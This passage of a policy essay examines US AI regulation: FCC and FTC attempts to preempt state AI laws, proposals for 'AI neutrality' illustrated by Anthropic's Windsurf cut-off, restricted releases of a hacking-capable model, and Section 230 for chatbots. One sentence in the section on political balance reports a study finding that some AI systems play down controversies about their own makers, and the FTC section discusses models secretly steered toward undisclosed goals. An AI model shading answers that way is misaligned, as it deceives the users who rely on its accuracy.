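- *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The FCC wanted state regulators to adopt its method of writing off the cost of telephone equipment. Congress had left rates for calls within a state to the states, so the FCC could not force them.

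An agency's decision not to regulate can therefore bind the states only if the agency could have regulated. When the FCC gave up its power over broadband, it put itself in the same position as when it lost the *Louisiana* case. The Second Circuit (2024) followed the same reasoning, with one judge dissenting, when it upheld a New York law that requires broadband companies to offer cheap plans to poor households.

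Under Title II, the FCC may "forbear", or decline to apply parts of the law, and the states may then not apply those parts either. The *Mozilla* majority pointed out that the agency could have overridden the states by keeping broadband in Title II and forbearing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Upholds FCC Deregulation of Broadband Service* (2019). The Sixth Circuit's ruling has since removed that option.

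### The FCC looks for authority over AI

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked the FCC to examine whether state AI rules interfered with the agency's duties under the Communications Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations* (2025) reported that FCC chairman Brendan Carr then suggested overriding rules like those of California and New York. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) quoted his reference to "heavy handed" state laws and cited experts who doubted he had the power to override them.

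On 30 September the FCC opened an inquiry into the permits and fees that slow companies laying cables. The agency also asked whether state limits on AI might effectively prohibit companies from providing wireline telecommunications services, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

In the December executive order, Trump told the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could have overridden the main requirements of the frontier AI laws in California and New York. Carr told senators that month that the FCC would open the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop.

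The order did not override any state law by itself, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains, and companies must keep obeying state laws until a court strikes them down. Its drafters also called for Congress to help create a national standard, which makes it harder to argue that state laws conflict with one already in force.

Twenty-three attorneys general replied to the FCC's inquiry on 17 December. The National Law Review's list includes Tennessee and Utah as well as California and Massachusetts. They argued that the AI question was too vague to lead to a valid rule and that the FCC cannot override state laws on information services it has no power to regulate. The laws at stake covered matters such as AI-assisted rent setting, scams and the right to opt out of automated decisions. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* quotes the attorneys general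 as saying that none of these laws was "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks".

### Harold Feld's argument

Harold Feld, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, set out the fullest version of the legal case in the group's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, written shortly before the FCC opened its inquiry. The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, but that power doesn't override state laws until Congress uses it. Congress can override them expressly, regulate a field so fully that it leaves no room for them, or authorise an agency to write rules that override them. No federal statute overrides state AI laws in general, and the Communications Act expressly keeps a role for the states, so the FCC would have to rely on its own authority to write such rules.

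Carr had described Section 253, part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, as covering state laws that block "modern infrastructure". The text is narrower and forbids state requirements that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone's ability to provide a telecommunications service. Congress wrote it to stop states from protecting local telephone monopolies from new competitors. A chatbot generates and retrieves information, which is close to the statutory definition of an information service. The broadband connection that carries its answers is not a telecommunications service either, so a state law on chatbots is two steps removed from anything Section 253 protects.

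Feld also discusses ancillary authority. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit stopped the FCC from requiring television receivers to comply with an anti-copying signal, because the agency's power over broadcasting did not extend to what a device does after the transmission ends. An AI model likewise operates before or after anything travels over a network. In an earlier case, the FCC could not require broadcasters to add spoken descriptions of on-screen action, because its general power over broadcasting did not let it dictate particular content.

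Other provisions give the FCC no stronger basis for overriding state AI laws. Its power to forbid unreasonable practices covers telecommunications, and its power over radio has little to do with AI models. Section 706 of the 1996 Act directs the FCC to encourage broadband deployment. An earlier FCC treated the section as a grant of power, but in the 2018 order, which Carr voted for as a commissioner, the FCC read it only as a statement of policy.

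Feld mistakenly suggests that AI may not count as an information service, because the statute defines such services as working "via telecommunications" and, in his view, broadband is no longer telecommunications. The Act separates telecommunications, the transmission itself, from a telecommunications *service*, the sale of transmission to the public. A broadband company can use transmission without selling it separately, so a chatbot's answers would still travel by telecommunications. Feld's main argument doesn't depend on this claim, since the FCC has almost no direct power over information services anyway.

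### The best case for the FCC

Judge Stephen Williams, who dissented in *Mozilla*, thought that Congress had let the FCC choose between regulating broadband and leaving it alone, and that a choice to leave it alone must bind the states as well. Otherwise any state could bring back what the FCC had repealed, and the choice would mean little. This is a serious objection to the majority, but it supports overriding state AI laws less than it supported overriding state broadband laws, because the dissent relied on judges' deference to the agency's reading of the statute, which *Loper Bright* ended, and the FCC never had a similar choice about AI.

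The FCC also has some historical support. The Federalist Society's *The Preemption Predicament over Broadband Internet Access Services* describes a long-standing FCC policy of preventing states from regulating information services by leaving those services unregulated. In 2018 the Eighth Circuit applied that policy to stop Minnesota from regulating Charter's internet telephone service. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, but Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch doubted that a mere policy of not regulating can override state law. An FCC lawyer would cite this case first, but it would not bind courts outside the Eighth Circuit.

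The FCC's most promising route to overriding state AI laws would be to write an actual rule. After the break-up of AT&T, the FCC at first made the regional telephone companies keep their data services in separate businesses. It later replaced this requirement with lighter safeguards and prohibited states from requiring separation. The Ninth Circuit upheld that prohibition in 1994 because a state order to separate the businesses would have undone the federal rule. In 2022 the same court held that this precedent did not apply to California's net neutrality law, because the FCC had adopted no comparable rule for the law to undo. The *Mozilla* judges also wrote that the FCC could still challenge a particular state practice if it could show that the practice "actually undermines the 2018 Order". The Benton Institute's *Conflict Preemption of State Net Neutrality Efforts After Mozilla* uses this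 passage to warn net neutrality advocates against overconfidence.

A federal AI disclosure standard seems designed to use this opening. But the FCC would first need authority to write the standard, and Feld says it has none. The agency tried something similar with its 2018 broadband order, which required internet providers to disclose any blocking or slowing of traffic. The providers argued that this requirement displaced stricter state rules, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed.

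The FCC has authority over some uses of AI. Congress gave it power over calls made with artificial voices, and in February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count. Section 253 might also let it override a state law that required a human to approve every automated decision in running a telephone network, if the burden were heavy enough. Even then, it protects state rules that treat competitors alike and are necessary for public safety or consumer rights. Neither power covers state laws on how developers manage catastrophic risk in frontier models.

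When the FCC moved from asking questions to proposing rules in June 2026, it proposed none on AI. The four proposals in its *Build America* (2026) cover permit deadlines, fee caps, in-kind payments and networks that carry several kinds of service. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026) notes that the agency added state regulation of broadband prices as an example of what it might forbid. In August, a Minneapolis suburb told the FCC that it could not intervene in a local dispute with a broadband provider, arguing that broadband is not a telecommunications service (Law360's *Bid For FCC Preemption 'Dead On Arrival,' Minn. City Says*). In September, a cable industry group insisted that the FCC could forbid state regulation of broadband prices (Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*).

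The reply period for the proposed rules closed on 5 November. The separate AI disclosure proceeding that Carr promised senators does not appear to have begun. In late November, Broadband Breakfast listed the year's main attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC statement.

### Why the rulings carry over

Many participants in this dispute were also involved in the fight over net neutrality. Of the 23 attorneys general who wrote to the FCC, 16 came from offices that had filed a joint brief supporting California in the net neutrality case, and California itself had been the defendant. Public Knowledge also filed a brief in that case. Feld had been warning since 2010 that an FCC without power over broadband could not override the states, and he wrote a long analysis of the 2019 decision, *Mozilla v. FCC Reaction*, on his blog, Wetmachine.

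Senator Cruz's appeal to the 1990s depends on AI being like the early internet, but the argument from *Mozilla* works even if AI is nothing like broadband. The rule in *Mozilla* came from cases about oil tankers and telephone accounting, and it applies to any agency and any subject. The feature test therefore depends only on what Congress has authorised, and Congress has given the FCC almost no authority over AI models.

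The rule also implies that state AI laws will survive agency action unless Congress steps in. No federal agency has overridden one so far, but this is weak evidence for the prediction, because no court has ruled on the question and the FCC may have dropped AI from its cable proposals for practical reasons.

### The FTC's "accuracy" statement

The FTC has a stronger legal position than the FCC because it has power over AI companies. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost every industry, and the agency has already acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do. On 1 July 2026, as the executive order had directed, it voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems.

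Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. The agency argues that AI companies have led customers to expect systems that try to give faithful and accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its model towards another goal, such as correcting for what it regards as historical injustice, may be deceiving them. Honest errors are not deception, and a company can avoid liability by disclosing the goal prominently enough. But obeying a state law is not a defence, and a state law that requires the deception is preempted.

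The FTC's main example is Colorado's law on AI discrimination. The agency worries that developers will distort their models' answers to avoid liability for customers' discriminatory use of the models.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) replied that developers can comply with Colorado's law without misleading anyone. From January 2027, the state's revised law will require developers to supply documentation and businesses to notify people affected by automated decisions. It also divides responsibility between developers and their customers for discrimination that other state laws already forbid.

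The FTC's own remedy also weakens its claim that state and federal law conflict. If disclosure cures the deception, a developer can comply with both laws by adjusting its model for Colorado and telling users. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that state laws can still obstruct federal policy by pushing developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. That might be true of some future law, but Section 5 has coexisted with state consumer protection law for decades, and a court would probably want evidence that a specific state requirement forces a company to mislead.

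State frontier laws look even safer, since they make more information available to users. The proposal could cause a different problem for frontier developers, who have to balance accuracy against safety in general-purpose models. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests serves a goal its user did not ask for. The developer would presumably have to rely on its public usage policies to show that it had warned people.

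The three groups also borrowed from the net neutrality fight. In 2005 the FCC adopted an Internet Policy Statement but said it was not making rules. Three years later, after Free Press and Public Knowledge filed a complaint, it tried to enforce the statement's principles against Comcast and lost in court. The groups quote the court's remark that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". The judges were discussing policy declarations that Congress had written into statutes, but if even those cannot give an agency new power, a statement the agency writes itself can't either.

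The groups also object on free speech grounds, arguing that the FTC would become a judge of which answers are true and that a future commission with other politics could use the same theory against model outputs about vaccines or climate change. The FTC would probably answer that it is policing misleading claims about a product, which the First Amendment does not protect. The public comment period closed on 31 July, and the statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

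### Pressure that does not need preemption

The executive order also uses money and lawsuits, which can change a state's behaviour even if the FCC and FTC theories fail. States with "onerous" AI laws become ineligible for the federal broadband funds left over after they have paid for new networks. The government can withhold a grant without proving that a state's law is invalid, although a state could argue in court that Congress never authorised the condition.

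The order also created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's 2024 law. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced it with the notice-based version, which Governor Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law dropped many of the old one's safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had been asking legislators to revise the 2024 law since he signed it.

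## Net neutrality for AI models

The broadband lawsuits decided which governments may impose net neutrality. A former White House technology official and a former FCC chairman now want to extend net neutrality to AI. Most companies that build AI products buy access to a model from a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Their software sends requests to the model and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). Under AI neutrality, the developer could not discriminate unreasonably among these customers, even if one of them competes with its own products.

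### Wu's case for neutral networks

The idea of net neutrality comes from the law professor Tim Wu, whose paper *Network Neutrality, Broadband Discrimination* (2003) described the internet as a platform on which developers of email, games and other applications compete for users. Wu did not want the network's owner to pick the winners, because nobody can predict which applications will prove most useful, and owners tend to prefer the way they already do business.

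Wu studied the 2002 customer terms of the ten largest cable operators and six major DSL operators (which sell broadband over telephone lines). All ten cable operators banned commercial use of a home connection, and four restricted home networks. AT&T Broadband called connecting extra computers "theft of service". When a customer complained that Comcast did not allow a secure link to an employer's network, the company suggested a $95-a-month professional plan.

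The operators mostly wanted to charge business users more or save capacity, which Wu accepted as legitimate aims. He objected to banning whole types of application to achieve them, because the bans also hurt developers and other users, whose losses the operator does not bear. An operator worried about online games, for example, could charge for heavy use of bandwidth but not block games.

Wu's model law let customers use their connection in any way that was "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental", a phrase from a 1956 case about a privacy cup that fitted onto a telephone. Operators could restrict use only for listed reasons, such as obeying the law, protecting the network or other users, and keeping the service secure. Wu also warned that neutrality "depends entirely on what set of subjects you choose to be neutral among". A network that treats all data alike in effect favours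 email over phone calls, because a short delay ruins a call but not an email.

### The Vanderbilt proposal

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a January report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, applies Wu's idea to foundation models. Asad Ramzanali was chief of staff at the White House science office. The proposal clearly has its origin in telecom policy. Ramzanali and Rajan cite Wu's paper on the first page of their argument, thank him for comments, and model their main clause on section 202 of the Communications Act, which forbids telephone companies to discriminate.

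Tom Wheeler, the FCC chairman who led the adoption of the 2015 broadband rules, also applied the idea of net neutrality to AI. In a January address to a meeting at the European Parliament, published by Brookings as *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), he named data, computing power and models as three chokepoints where a few companies could decide who can compete. In May, Ramzanali and Wheeler called for a ban on unjust discrimination in price, speed and quality of service in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026). They noted that the European Commission had recently decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services.

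The Vanderbilt report includes a sample statute. Its main clause outlaws "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among "similarly situated customers" in prices, access, speed, usage limits, reliability and the availability of model versions. The provider's own products count as customers, and so do companies it has invested in. Providers could still sell faster or better service at a higher price, provided the tiers did not create unreasonable discrimination. The statute would also forbid a provider to:

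- favour its affiliates when computing power is scarce;
- charge customers for switching models or using several at once;
- use a customer's private business information to compete with that customer;
- bundle model access with a product the model does not need.

Parts of Ramzanali and Rajan's proposed statute go much further than their argument supports. They argue about foundation models in the usual sense, but the statute defines one as any AI component that uses statistical techniques to turn inputs into outputs, which would include a spam filter. It also sets no minimum size for providers. Its ban on bundling has no exception for reasonable bundles, so it could stop a company from selling a model together with office software. Ramzanali and Rajan offer the text only as a blueprint, and Congress could correct all of these problems in drafting.

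### Windsurf and the "similarly situated" test

The report's main example is Windsurf, a start-up that sold an AI coding tool. By April 2025 it was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, and many of its users relied on Anthropic's Claude models. In early May the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf it would end the start-up's direct access to several Claude models within five days. Users complained, and some left for competitors.

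A spokesperson for Anthropic said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said at a conference that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, competed with Windsurf, but neither the spokesperson nor Kaplan gave that as a reason in these statements.

Ramzanali and Rajan write that under their rule Anthropic could not have cut Windsurf off. Their sample text makes this less certain, because it does not define "similarly situated". Windsurf and Cursor, another independent coding tool, both bought Claude for the same purpose, so at first they clearly were similarly situated. Once OpenAI seemed about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic could have argued that the two companies no longer were.

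The telephone rule would have left less room for that argument. Section 202 forbids unreasonable discrimination in connection with "like communication service", so whether two customers want the same service matters much more than who owns them. The Vanderbilt paper instead uses the phrase "similarly situated customers", which invites a dispute about the customer's identity.

The facts still give Windsurf a reasonable case. Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI, yet its coding tool, GitHub Copilot, also runs on Claude. OpenAI's start-up fund led an early investment in Cursor's maker. Anthropic did not reject customers merely for having ties to OpenAI, although a minority stake is different from full ownership. Anthropic would also find it harder to use the capacity argument under the sample statute. If computing power was scarce, the statute would have let the company ration it but not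 reserve it for Claude Code. Outsiders do not know how Anthropic divided its computing power.

The sale to OpenAI fell through. Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other staff and to license its technology. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest. By November 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models, and its default was based on Claude. The lasting damage came from losing supply suddenly while customers were choosing between rival products. Telephone companies normally need the FCC's approval before they discontinue a service. The Vanderbilt text requires providers to publish their policies on refusing service but sets no notice period. A minimum notice period, such as six months, would have addressed much of Windsurf's complaint without deciding whether a company must supply its main rival indefinitely.

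### Is the model market like a telephone network?

The telephone rule mattered because most customers had only one telephone company. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can serve all the demand at lower cost than several firms could. A second telephone company had to lay its own wires along the same streets, which made each call more expensive.

Foundation models have some of the same features, since training is expensive and a finished model can serve many customers. Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly. He and Ganesh Sitaraman added in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that model developers depend on chips and cloud computing, which a few firms dominate. Ramzanali and Rajan also cite Vipra and Korinek, who in 2023 found a "strong tendency towards market concentration", and a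 2024 RAND assessment of natural monopoly conditions.

The importance of a high fixed cost depends on the size of the market, so a high cost alone does not settle the matter. Suppose a leading model costs $3 billion to develop. Five companies doing the same work would spend $12 billion more than one company would. Businesses spent $177 billion on deploying AI in 2026, according to Menlo Ventures (2026), a venture capital firm. The extra $12 billion would equal only about 7 percent of that total, though the total includes much besides model access. Each answer also uses computing power, so the cost of serving one more customer matters more than it did for a telephone call. Anthropic's capacity argument in the Windsurf case depended on this.

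David Lawrence, then the Justice Department's antitrust policy director, pointed out in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* (2024) that three large mobile networks compete in the United States despite enormous fixed costs. He was more worried about the products built on top. In 1982, when AT&T still owned the local Bell companies, they bought 92 percent of their equipment from AT&T's own manufacturer. In 1986, after the break-up, they bought 58 percent from it.

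Surveys of business customers show how much the leading model companies' positions have changed since 2023. The 2023 to 2025 figures below come from Menlo Ventures. Willison (2024) quotes the 2024 row, and Ramzanali and Rajan quote the late 2025 row. The 2026 figures come from Ramp, which sells corporate payment cards, and appear in The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* and Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*.

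| Date | Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Share of the enterprise market | 50% | 12% | not given |
| Late 2024 | Share of the enterprise market | 34% | 24% | not given |
| Mid-2025 | Share of enterprise API usage | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| Late 2025 | Share of API spending | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| April 2026 | Businesses that pay the company | 32.3% | 34.4% | not given |
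| July 2026 | Businesses that pay the company | 39.5% | 42.4% | not given |

The Ramp figures count customers, not how much each one spends, and a business can pay both companies. Other measures disagree about who leads. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI's share of enterprise spending at about 56 percent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, and each investor's survey ranks the company it invested in first. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reported an August survey in which 33 percent of companies named OpenAI as their main platform for building AI agents, 24 percent named Google and 11 percent named Anthropic. The same month, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported another shift in Ramp's data.

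By Menlo's figures, OpenAI's share fell by half in about eighteen months, which did not happen to telephone companies that owned the only wire into a customer's house. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52 percent of businesses that used Anthropic or OpenAI used both. These figures are good evidence against a lasting monopoly but weaker evidence of open competition. The top three companies held 77 percent of usage in mid-2025 and 88 percent of spending by the end of that year, so customers were mostly moving among the same few suppliers.

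Ramzanali and Rajan fear a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader can exploit its customers for a few months. Whether a leader could do so depends on the cost of switching to a rival. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) explains one source of lock-in: a business that tests and adjusts its product around one family of models gains know-how that makes the next model in that family cheaper to adopt. Wheeler adds that when OpenAI changed how developers reached GPT-3.5, the developers of hundreds of applications faced costly rewrites. However, software that routes requests among several companies' models has made switching easier.

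Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, protect customers more fully, since the developer cannot cut off anyone who already has a copy. But Wheeler cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech in which closed models accounted for about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue. Narechania and Sitaraman also point out that a business running an open model still needs chips and a cloud provider. An open model is often a workable substitute for ordinary tasks, but a business that needs the most capable models may have only two or three suppliers.

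### When discrimination pays, and whom to regulate

Even a company with competitors may gain from treating some customers badly. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, modelled a provider that sells its own application and also sells model access to rival application makers. If it gives the rivals slower or worse service, some of their users move to its own product. But some rivals stop buying access, and it loses their fees. In the model, discrimination pays when

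α · m · s₀ · [(1 − s₀) + s] > p · ρ · η / q

The left side is the gain from winning users. α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the model, m is the provider's profit margin on its own application, s₀ is that application's market share, and s is the market share of each rival's application. The right side is the lost income from access, which depends on the price of access (p), the probability that a rival buys it (ρ), how strongly that probability responds to quality (η), and the quality rivals receive (q). The provider therefore has more reason to discriminate if its own application is very profitable, and less if rivals can easily leave.

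Besanson also estimated how large the quality gap would be at each company, but these numbers deserve little weight. He gives Google a gap of about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. But with his own inputs for Google (α = 0.80, m = 0.40 and twenty rivals), the left side of the formula cannot exceed about 0.08, and under his assumptions neither can the gap.

The general direction of the argument holds even without the numbers. Anthropic earned about 80 percent of its revenue from business customers and API access, so it had little reason to degrade that service in general, but more reason to do so in coding, where Claude Code competes with its customers. As of April 2026, Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service. Developers did complain that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse. Anthropic denied deliberately diverting computing power from it, and outsiders could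 not tell who was right. Besanson proposes an audit that would send identical requests through a company's own application and its API, then compare speed and errors over several months.

Critics of neutrality rules think antitrust law can handle the cases that do arise. *Title II*, a 2024 paper by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank sceptical of regulation, makes this argument about broadband. Antitrust judges weigh a practice's harms against its benefits, whereas neutrality rules may forbid useful practices in advance and push every company to sell the same product. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that antitrust cases take years and fix one company at a time. A start-up that loses its supplier in five days will fail before the court rules.

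Supporters disagree about which providers to cover. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), by Besanson and Celani, would impose duties only after regulators had shown that many businesses depend on a provider, that switching is costly, and that the provider competes with its customers. Ramzanali and Rajan would cover every provider. Ramzanali told a Senate subcommittee in July that the conflict of interest exists "regardless of which company happens to be ahead" (*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026). The rapid changes in market share support him, since a list of dominant companies could be out of date before a regulator finished it, but they also weaken the case for treating every provider as a monopolist. A sensible compromise would cover all providers above a certain size that compete with their own customers.

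### What happened when broadband rules came and went

Opponents of net neutrality made a forecast that also bears on AI. Fulmer (2006), in *When Discrimination Is Good*, predicted that broadband companies would not expand network capacity unless they could discriminate by content and charge video services that competed with their own. Wu had already argued that owners would still gain other advantages from building a network, such as the ability to guarantee quality on it. Supporters of net neutrality rules warned that without them, companies would block or slow competing services.

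Neither warning fits what followed. ICLE reports that since 2021 more households have been online, speeds have risen, prices have fallen, and more homes have had a choice of provider. No federal net neutrality rules were in force during those years, so repeal did not ruin the internet. But California's rules were, and ICLE does not compare investment there with other states. New wireless and satellite services also improved the market. The evidence therefore does not show that net neutrality rules helped or hurt investment.

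Discrimination occurred, though usually in a milder form than blocking. AT&T let its mobile customers watch HBO Max, which it then owned, without using up their data allowance, while a rival's films counted against it. AT&T ended the offer nationwide in 2021, when California's law took effect. Similar offers had existed under the federal rules of 2015. The FCC warned AT&T and Verizon about them in late 2016, and its staff published a report criticizing them in the last days of the Obama administration. The FCC's new leadership withdrew the report within a month.

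The threat of regulation also changed behaviour, which makes the effect of the rules hard to measure. By 2003 Comcast and Cox had told the FCC that they had dropped their restrictions on secure links to employers' networks, although there was no net neutrality rule at the time. If AI follows the same course, cut-offs like Windsurf's will be rare, and favouritism will more often consist of discounts, free credits or early access for a provider's own products and partners. A neutrality law that covered only refusals of service would miss most of this favouritism.

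### Refusing customers for safety

Model providers also refuse service for reasons that broadband companies seldom have. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to about a dozen partners through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. Other customers could buy only the less capable Claude Opus 4.7. A strict equal-access rule would have forbidden this arrangement, and releasing the model to everyone would have given attackers the same tool.

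Wu's model law allowed operators to block viruses and attacks, and Ramzanali and Rajan want exceptions for fraud and security risks. The exceptions in their sample text do not cover the Mythos release well. They let a provider obey court orders and refuse to serve foreign adversaries and people on certain government lists. Read literally, the clause on malicious activity means only that the law does not require providers to guard against abuse, though Ramzanali and Rajan presumably meant to let them do so. Most of the customers who could not buy Mythos were not on any list and had done nothing wrong. Anthropic would have had to argue that its restriction was reasonable under the general clause, or that its partners were not "similarly situated" to everyone else.

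The ban on favouring affiliates could cause another problem, because the Glasswing partners included Google and Microsoft, which have both invested in Anthropic. Besanson treats their inclusion as a sign of fairness, since they also compete with Anthropic. Under the Vanderbilt text, however, they are affiliates, so a company left out of the programme could accuse Anthropic of giving scarce access to its investors.

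Besanson would presume a restricted release legitimate if the provider published its reasons in advance, admitted every organisation with a comparable legitimate need, and stated the technical conditions for wider release. He judged that Anthropic had met these conditions. In June the company put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The second condition is the hardest to meet, because thousands of banks, hospitals and software firms need to find their own security flaws, and each additional partner makes a leak more likely.

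After the *Carterfone* decision, AT&T could keep a device off its network only by showing harm. That worked because engineers could test a device on a line, and a faulty one did limited damage. A dangerous AI model may harm people who never dealt with its provider, and proof of the danger may come only after an attack. A rule that made developers prove harm before refusing a customer would push them towards selling too freely.

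In his Senate testimony, Ramzanali also asked Congress to require government testing of models before release. He does not present testing as an answer to this problem, but it could help. An agency that had tested a model could confirm that the danger was real, which would make it harder for a provider to use safety as an excuse for hurting a competitor. Testing still could not settle which hospitals or banks should get access. To help with that, a provider that withholds a model for safety should also be barred from selling its own products built on the model to the kinds of customers it turns away.

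An exception written this way would separate the two Anthropic cases fairly well. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of what the model could do, but it stopped selling to Windsurf because of who might own the company. No safety exception would have protected the Windsurf decision.

### Equal access and political balance

People also use "neutrality" to describe the content of a model's answers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), which found that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them, uses the word this way and compares this kind of neutrality with the older debates about internet traffic and search results. OpenAI has published standards aimed at neutral answers, and xAI describes its Grok model as "politically neutral". The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy also concerns what models say.

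An equal-access rule would not address bias in a model's answers. A provider could offer every business the same price and speed while its model gave them all the same slanted answers. Conversely, a provider with a balanced model could still cut off a competitor. The telephone comparison is also much weaker for content than for access. A telephone company delivers a message that someone else composed, so regulators can check whether it arrived unchanged. As Lawrence points out, a model produces the content itself, so there is no original to compare it with.

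The two meanings overlap when an assistant chooses products for its user. If a chatbot asked to book a hotel always picks a booking site that its developer owns, its answers are biased and competing sites lose access to customers. Besanson would require providers to record which services the assistant could have chosen, which one it picked, and any commercial relationship that influenced the choice. An auditor could check those records without judging whether the model's political answers were balanced.

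## Section 230 and what chatbots say

A caller who tells a lie over the telephone is liable for it, and the telephone company is not. Section 230 gives websites similar protection for what their users write, although websites, unlike telephone companies, are free to edit or delete it. A chatbot developer differs from both because its own software composes the words. No American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a developer whose chatbot makes up something harmful. The closest rulings concern AI tools that write advertisements.

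### Why Congress wrote Section 230

Before 1996, an online service could increase its legal risk by removing offensive posts. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a company sued CompuServe, an early online service, over statements in a gossip newsletter on one of its forums. A contractor produced the newsletter, and CompuServe did not review it before publication. The federal judge ruled for CompuServe, comparing it to a library or bookshop, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knew or had reason to know about the defamation.

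A New York judge reached the opposite result four years later in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. An anonymous user of Prodigy's finance message board had accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service, screened messages for offensive language and appointed board leaders who could delete posts. Because Prodigy exercised this control, the judge treated it like a newspaper, which is responsible for everything it prints. (The firm's leaders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

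These rulings gave services that wanted to limit their liability a reason to stop moderating. The Ninth Circuit said in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that decisions like the one against Prodigy had "created a perverse incentive not to moderate any offensive content". Cox and Wyden, then both members of the House, proposed Section 230 in August 1995 to remove that incentive.

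The main sentence of Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service, or a user of one, as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Congress defined an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". The words "in part" matter for AI because a service and a user can both be responsible for the same statement, so the service can lose its protection even when the user helped write it.

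### The material contribution test

Every website contributes something to its users' posts, even if it only supplies a text box, so judges look at whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's 2008 decision in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*. Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people who wanted them. It required subscribers to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and it used the answers to decide who saw which listings. The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content because it required this information. But the site kept its protection for an open comments box, even though some subscribers wrote discriminatory comments there.

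The judges also gave an example that fits AI unusually well. A site that corrects a user's spelling stays protected, but a site that removes "not" from a message saying someone "did not steal the artwork" loses protection, because the edit creates the libel. A tiny edit that changes the meaning can therefore matter more than a complete rewrite that preserves it.

The limits of the test are unclear. In 2025 the Second Circuit considered EZ Lynk, which runs a kind of app store for software that customises cars, including some apps that defeated emissions controls. The judges let the government's case proceed because the company had allegedly worked with the makers of those apps before its launch. The law professor Eric Goldman objects in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* that all app stores work with developers to make sure apps are compatible. If that much involvement is enough,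 a company that trains its own model will find it very hard to deny a role in what the model writes.

Lawyers often explain the test with a metaphor from communications networks. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) likens a protected platform to the owner of a pipe, who is not responsible for the water, and advises companies to keep their AI tools neutral towards content. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) describes early social media platforms as largely like carriers and later ones, with their curated feeds, as more like publishers.

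The metaphor of a neutral pipe misrepresents the statute. Congress wrote Section 230 to protect services like Prodigy, which was not neutral. Goldman points out that the protection covers decisions to remove posts as much as decisions to leave them up. A common carrier has to accept everyone's messages, whereas an online service can choose among them and loses its protection only when it helps to author something unlawful. An AI developer therefore needs to show that somebody else supplied the unlawful part of the answer, not that its model is neutral.

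### A quotation, a summary and an invention

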